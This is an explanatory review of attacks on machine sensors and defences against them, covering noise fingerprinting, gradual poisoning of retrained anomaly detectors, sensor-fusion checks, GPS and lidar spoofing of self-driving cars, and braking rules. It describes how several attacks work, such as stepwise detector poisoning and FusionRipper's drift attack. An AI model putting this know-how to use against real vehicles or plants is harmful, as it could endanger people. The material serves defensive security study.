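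Fingerprints work well for detecting a replaced sensor or invented data with the wrong noise. They work less well against an injected signal, because the genuine sensor still produces the reading. If a radio wave adds a steady 3°C to the thermometer's reading, the thermometer's own noise may hardly change.

Ahmed and colleagues detected one kind of analog injection. They pointed ultrasonic sensors at a wall and sent false echoes from another transmitter. Their classifier detected these echoes 99.3% to 100% of the time, which they attribute to a change in the noise. However, they trained the classifier on labelled examples of the attack, so it did not have to recognise an unfamiliar one. The features also included the average reading, so the classifier may have detected the attack from the false distance itself. Their mathematical argument shows only that the attacker's signal adds energy,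 not that the sensor's noise changes.

Replaying recorded noise defeats the fingerprint, just as replaying recorded readings defeats a residual test. To detect this, Ahmed and colleagues propose a device, perhaps on a buoy in the tank, that sends the sensor false echoes at random times. The echoes should change the noise noticeably but stay close enough to the true value not to affect the plant. If the noise in the received data stays the same, someone is probably replacing the data. An attacker who watched for the change would need about a minute to recognise it, so the copied noise would arrive too late. The method is a kind of watermark added to the measured quantity instead of the command.

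### Detectors that keep learning

A detector that keeps learning can learn to classify an attack as normal over weeks, much as a state estimator can adjust to false readings within minutes. Factories often need such detectors because the normal relation between readings changes as pumps wear and valves stick. A model trained on last year's data would eventually flag ordinary operation as an attack, so operators retrain it on recent data.

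*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) studies how an attacker could use this retraining. The main detector in the study was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a series of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the readings. It reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the residual. The operator retrains it only on data that raised no alarm.

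The attacker controls one sensor and wants the detector to accept a particular false pattern later. In the simpler of two methods, the attacker starts with normal data and moves it halfway towards that pattern. If this would raise an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. Once a step passes, the detector learns from the false data, so the attacker can then move further. Each step adds one poisoning sample, a stretch of falsified data long enough to contain the sensor's normal cycle.

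They tested this on a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. Its controllers react to every false reading, so a careless poisoning sample could shut the plant down early or disturb other sensors enough to raise an alarm. The attackers therefore trained one model to predict how the other readings would change and another to predict a shutdown. All four planned attacks succeeded, after 4 to 11 poisoning samples. The retrained detector raised no alarm in three of them, and in the fourth it raised one just before the plant shut down, too late to be useful.

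This attacker knew everything about the detector and could set the sensor's reading exactly. The false readings in the final attacks lasted about two to three hours. Someone who had replaced the sensor or controlled its cable could do this, but an injected signal that changes with distance and temperature would be much harder to control that precisely for that long. Knowledge of the detector also mattered. Poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues designed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 configurations when they used it against another type of network, although it did reduce the residual.

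Several changes made poisoning harder. With a lower alarm threshold, the attacker had to take smaller steps, and some attacks became impossible. On data from a water treatment plant, the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Examining longer series of readings also helped, and lowered a combined score for detection and false alarms only from 0.85 to 0.82. Two detectors together were harder to poison than either alone. In a test on artificial data, the attacker needed 8 poisoning samples before a detector that examined 2 readings at a time accepted the attack, 5 for one that examined 22, and 62 when the data had to satisfy both.

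An operator could also keep a copy of the original model and limit how far later versions may drift from it. An attacker's small changes would then add up to a visible one. Real wear would eventually reach the same limit, so someone would have to inspect the sensor before accepting a new baseline.

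## Comparing sensors and responding when they disagree

A second sensor can check a reading without a model of the machine. If the room thermometer reports 22°C and another on the opposite wall reports 19°C, at least one of them is probably wrong. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to raise both readings by about the same amount.

How much a second thermometer helps depends on whether one signal can affect both. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying either thermometer. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of falsifying both is 1%. If the same signal always falsifies both or neither, the chance is still 10%, and the second thermometer adds no protection.

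### Shared weaknesses

Gyroscopes of the same model resonate at almost the same frequency, so one tone can disturb them all, and taking a vote among three doesn't solve this. Different models usually resonate at different frequencies, which Xiao and colleagues give as a reason why attacking several sensors at once is hard. An attacker could still play two tones, but would have to know both frequencies and produce enough sound at each. Xiao and colleagues suggest building several transducers with different resonances into one accelerometer, so that a single tone leaves at least one of them unaffected.

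Conducted EMI can still reach sensors of different models if they share wiring. If the resulting errors differ in size, the disagreement would reveal the attack. But the system would have no unaffected sensor to rely on.

Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to share a weakness. But they measure different quantities, so the defender needs an equation that relates those quantities.

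### Checking a gyroscope against a magnetometer

Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues (2019), in *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)*, used two sensors that most phones already contain. A gyroscope measures how fast the phone is turning, and a magnetometer measures the magnetic field around it. When the phone turns one way, the Earth's field appears to turn the other way. If ω is the phone's rotation and B is the measured field, both as three-dimensional vectors, then

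dB/dt = −ω × B.

The left side uses only the magnetometer, and the right side also uses the gyroscope. Suppose a phone lies flat on a table where the horizontal part of the magnetic field is 20 microtesla, and sound makes its gyroscope report a rotation of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second around the vertical axis. If the phone were really turning, the magnetometer's reading would change by 0.5 × 20 = 10 microtesla per second. The reading stays constant because the phone is not moving, and this mismatch shows that the reported rotation is false.

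The detector computes the squared difference between the two sides and raises an alarm if 80% of the values in a short window exceed a threshold. In real-time tests with sound and magnetic attacks, it was 97% to 99% accurate on two Android phones and 95.7% accurate on a small sensor board. On data recorded from an iPhone, it was only 74.4% accurate. Even 97% is low for continuous use, because with one-second windows it would mean about 108 false alarms an hour if errors were equally common on clean and attacked data.

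The equation assumes a steady, uniform magnetic field, so walking past an iron beam or an electric motor could cause a false alarm. The magnetometer also can't reveal a false rotation around the direction of the field, because ω × B is then zero.

The two sensors were not fully independent either. Sound did not affect the magnetometer, but a magnetic field at the gyroscope's resonant frequency slightly disturbed the gyroscope. Tharayil and colleagues suspect that the field made a metal cover inside the phone vibrate. They managed only to add noise to the gyroscope's readings this way, but an attacker who could control both sensors with one magnetic field would defeat the check.

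The method needs only software, and it shortened the estimated battery life of an idle phone by 1.6 minutes. Mitsubishi Electric demonstrated a similar comparison on a small drone, according to BINUS University's *New Security Technology Detects Malicious Cyberattacks on Drones, Cars, and Robots* (2019). The company's detector combines the accelerometer and magnetometer readings and compares the result with the gyroscope reading.

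### How the more certain sensor takes over

Many machines use sensor fusion, which merges readings from several sensors into one estimate. Fusion reduces ordinary noise but does not necessarily check whether the sensors agree.

Suppose a car measures its position with GPS and also by matching its lidar points to a map. If the two errors are independent and have standard deviations σ_G and σ_L, the most accurate weighted average gives GPS the weight

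w = σ_L² / (σ_G² + σ_L²)

and gives lidar the rest. If GPS is accurate to 1 metre and lidar to 0.1 metres, GPS gets a weight of about 1%, so a false shift of 2 metres in the GPS position moves the estimate by only 2 centimetres. On a featureless road, where lidar has little to match, its uncertainty may rise to 3 metres. GPS then gets a weight of 90%, and the same false shift moves the estimate by 1.8 metres.

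An outlier test, which rejects a reading that is too far from the others, becomes weaker at the same time. The expected difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of √(σ_G² + σ_L²), so a large uncertainty in the lidar position makes large differences look normal. The table uses the earlier limit of 2.58 standard deviations and ignores the noise in individual readings:

| Lidar uncertainty | Weight of GPS | Largest false GPS shift that passes | Error in the combined position |
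|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1% | 2.6 m | 0.03 m |
| 1 m | 50% | 3.6 m | 1.8 m |
| 3 m | 90% | 8.2 m | 7.3 m |

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a position error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, can be enough to take a car out of its lane.

A Kalman filter weighs its inputs in much the same way, using estimates of their uncertainty. In *Sensor CON-Fusion* (2018), Nashimoto and colleagues studied a filter that estimates tilt from an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer. Falsifying one sensor's readings was enough to change the combined result, because the filter could let one sensor dominate, as Xiao and colleagues describe.

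### Taking over a car's position estimate

FusionRipper, an attack described by Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) in *Drift with Devil*, exploits the same weakness in self-driving cars. It targets systems that combine GPS, lidar and inertial sensors in a Kalman filter and remove outliers (Won, 2019, *Security Analysis of Multi-Sensor Fusion based Localization in Autonomous Vehicles*). The attacker falsifies only the GPS signal and waits until the lidar and inertial estimates are both uncertain. The filter then gives GPS the most weight, so the attacker can pull the estimated position sideways. The car steers to correct an error that does not exist and leaves its lane.

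The outlier test can make this worse. Once false GPS readings have pulled the estimate far enough from the true position, a correct lidar position may look like the outlier, so the filter rejects the sensor that could have corrected the estimate.

On recordings of real drives, FusionRipper succeeded at least 97% of the time when the goal was to send the car off the road, and at least 91.3% when it was to move the car into oncoming traffic. Shen and colleagues could find effective attack settings within half a day. Tests on recorded data show how the position estimate fails, but not how a car's other safeguards would respond. The attack depends on driving conditions. *The Ghost Navigator*, a later project on the same problem, notes that higher speeds make the filter follow GPS more closely but also make GPS harder to spoof.

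Shen and colleagues recommend camera-based lane detection as a fail-safe. A camera that can see the lane markings measures the car's distance from them without using GPS or the map. This is a good choice because the attacker wants to change that distance. Lane detection would not help on an unmarked road and has other weaknesses, but the attacker would have to deceive the camera as well as the GPS receiver.

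### False objects that two sensors agree on

Sensor fusion is also common in object detection. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the software compares their results. In early fusion, the software combines the data before looking for objects. Early fusion uses more of the information in the data, but it does not produce separate results that a simple check could compare.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested whether early fusion would accept a false object that appeared in both camera and lidar data. They used 400 scenes from the KITTI driving dataset and put a false car or pedestrian 20 to 40 metres ahead in each. The system accepted 342 of them, or 85.5%:

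| False object | Scenes | Accepted | Average confidence when accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 (88%) | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 (83%) | 0.56 |

Khan and Hasan simulated all of these attacks by pasting pictures of real objects into the images and inserting matching points into the lidar data. They therefore assumed that an attacker can produce convincing data in both sensors, and tested only whether the detector accepts it. A detector that recognises most real cars should also recognise realistic copies of them.

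They also did not test the false camera image or the false lidar points alone. PointPillars, the system's central detector, was originally designed for lidar points only. If it would have accepted the false lidar points alone nearly as often, the result is weak evidence about coordinated attacks. The *ATLAS* results make this plausible, since a detector that also used cameras still accepted many false cars that existed only in the lidar data.

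A physical version would be much harder. The attacker would need to know how the car's camera and lidar are aligned and make both false signals appear within tens of milliseconds of each other. At 20 metres a second, a delay of 50 milliseconds would put the two false objects a metre apart. The proposed attack projects infrared light to fool the camera, but car cameras have filters that block most infrared, according to *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026).

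That review covers 48 studies, published from 2019 to 2025, of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars. Only seven examined attacks on sensor fusion, and even fewer examined coordinated attacks on several sensors. Sixteen proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they studied. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, also lists the fragility of sensor fusion among the field's overlooked problems. This evidence gives little reason to assume that a car is safe because it has several sensors, though it does not show that fusion is useless.

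### Deciding which sensor is wrong

When one thermometer reports 22°C and the other 19°C, the readings do not show which is false. If the true temperature is 19°C, averaging them leaves an error of 1.5°C. Choosing one at random leaves an error of either 0°C or 3°C, which also averages 1.5°C, but the average squared error is twice as large. Averaging is therefore safer if large errors are especially harmful. Tharayil and colleagues mention a similar option, adjusting the two sensors' readings until they agree, which would halve the attacker's effect.

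A third independent sensor can show which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong. Another option is to check each sensor separately for signs of attack. Tharayil and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as a signal's average, maximum and spread, and it was about 98% to 99% accurate in real-time tests on two phones. They propose using it alongside the comparison between sensors to identify which one is under attack. This should work for a crude attack that makes a signal look abnormal, but it cannot identify a sensor whose false readings are realistic, such as those replayed from a recording.

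The system then has several ways to respond:

| Response | Benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the suspected sensor | The machine can keep working normally | Excluding the wrong sensor gives the attacker more control |
| Use a fallback estimate | The machine can keep working for a while | The fallback is less accurate and may get worse over time |
| Slow down | More time to gather readings and a shorter stopping distance | Delays, and danger from faster traffic behind |
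| Stop | The machine no longer acts on false data | An attacker can cause a stop with a crude signal |

*Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (Lee, Cho and Min, 2017) uses residuals from an extended Kalman filter to detect and isolate a faulty sensor. The FusionRipper attack shows how this could isolate a correct sensor instead. If the estimate has already followed the false sensor, the correct sensors have the largest residuals.

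A system can fall back on other sensors when one is attacked. For example, software can estimate rotation from an accelerometer and a magnetometer, though less precisely than a gyroscope measures it. Some defences instead recover the true value from the attacked sensor's own signal, as PyCRA does for wheel speed and PULSAR-Net does for lidar.

For position, the usual fallback is dead reckoning, which starts from the last trusted position and adds up the vehicle's movement since then. Small errors in the inertial sensors accumulate. If an accelerometer has a constant error b, the position error after time t is

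½bt².

With a sideways error of 0.05 metres per second squared, a car that relied on the accelerometer alone would exceed the motorway limit of 0.74 metres after 5.4 seconds and be 90 metres off after a minute. Wheel sensors reduce this drift considerably, but dead reckoning still works only for a limited time.

### Keeping a position estimate under lidar spoofing

Nagata and colleagues developed an attack on lidar navigation and a defence that uses dead reckoning. Many robots use SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which estimates a robot's movement by matching each lidar scan to earlier ones. The attack, D-SLAMSpoof, injects a false wall that moves towards and away from the lidar, so the matching program interprets the wall's movement as the robot's own.

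In simulation, Nagata and colleagues placed the attacker at 100 points along each of three routes and counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 metres. D-SLAMSpoof succeeded 87.2% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for a wall that did not move. In an indoor test with a real lidar and a real laser, it succeeded nearly every time against three SLAM programs. However, the 100 trials in each test reran the software on recorded data rather than repeating the physical attack. The lidar was an older Velodyne with neither random timing nor a pulse fingerprint, and they expect the attack to be less effective on lidars with these features.

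Two of the three programs already combined lidar with an inertial sensor, so fusion did not prevent the attack. The defence, ISD-SLAM, uses a separate position estimate from inertial and wheel sensors, which false lidar points cannot influence. It compares the direction and speed of movement in the two estimates and adds the differences:

D = w₁ × direction error + w₂ × speed error.

If D exceeds a threshold, ISD-SLAM discards the lidar-based position and switches to dead reckoning. When the attack ends, it restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one, assuming the vehicle kept a constant velocity between detection and restart.

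In simulated attacks on two routes, the detector found 97% of the attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The defence also prevented the large position errors that occurred without it. Nagata and colleagues had chosen the weights and threshold on a different route, which makes the result more convincing, but they did not test the defence on a real robot. They acknowledge that good weights are hard to choose for an unknown route.

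ISD-SLAM always treats the lidar as the false sensor. This is reasonable against a laser attack, but an attacker who used sound to disturb the inertial sensors could make the system discard a correct position and follow a false one. A laser attack that shifted the position slowly might also keep D below the threshold, just as small attacks can pass a residual test. During a long attack, the fallback would drift.

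### Braking for objects that are not there

Stopping a car whenever two of its sensors disagree can be less safe than it seems, because an attacker can then stop the car by jamming either one. This is easier than steering the car somewhere, which requires precise control of its readings.

The rule for combining sensors determines which kind of attack is easier. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of adding a false object to the data of any one sensor, and a 20% chance of hiding a real object from it. If attempts on different sensors are independent, the results for a camera and a lidar are:

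| The car brakes if | Chance of braking for a false object | Chance of missing a real object |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an object | 36% | 4% |
| Both sensors report an object | 4% | 36% |

Which rule is better depends on the situation. Missing a pedestrian is usually worse than braking unnecessarily, which favours the first rule, but frequent emergency stops on a motorway can also kill people.

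Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, studied how a car's braking system responds to false objects. They used a driving simulator and altered the list of detected objects directly instead of attacking the lidar. The emergency brake was set to activate when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so at 30 metres a second, a stationary false object less than 36 metres away would trigger the brake.

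A false object caused emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs. In most of these cases, the object appeared for less than 0.3 seconds. Hiding a real car was more dangerous. When the car ahead disappeared from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision, because the controller treated the reappearing car as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds later.

Ganiuly and colleagues then changed the controller without trying to detect the attack. Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false braking by 63.7%. With a lidar that scans ten times a second, the rule delays braking for a real object by 0.2 seconds, or 6 metres at 30 metres a second. An attacker who can keep a false object in view for three consecutive frames can still trigger the brakes. Slowing down when detections became unstable reduced collisions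 with the hidden car from 27.3% to 9.4%, but journeys took 6.8% longer.

These percentages are rough at best, because some of the study's figures for normal driving conflict. The time to collision reportedly never fell below 1.6 seconds, yet the emergency brake, which was set to trigger at 1.2 seconds, activated in 6.1% of runs. The direction of the results is still plausible, because both changes address an obvious weakness in a controller that reacts to each frame separately.

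Slowing down is often a good compromise because braking distance depends on the square of speed. Decelerating at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 64 metres to stop from 100 kilometres an hour, but only 32 from 70. A car could therefore slow gently when only one sensor reports a distant object, and brake hard if the other confirms it or the object gets too close. A false alarm then delays the car by a few seconds instead of causing an emergency stop. An attacker could slow traffic by triggering alarms repeatedly, so the car should also record each disagreement and alert its operator.

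Some machines cannot stop safely. A drone that shuts off its motors falls, and a patient may depend on a pacemaker for every heartbeat. Designers of these machines have to provide a fallback that works without the suspected sensor, such as a controlled landing or pacing at a fixed rate.
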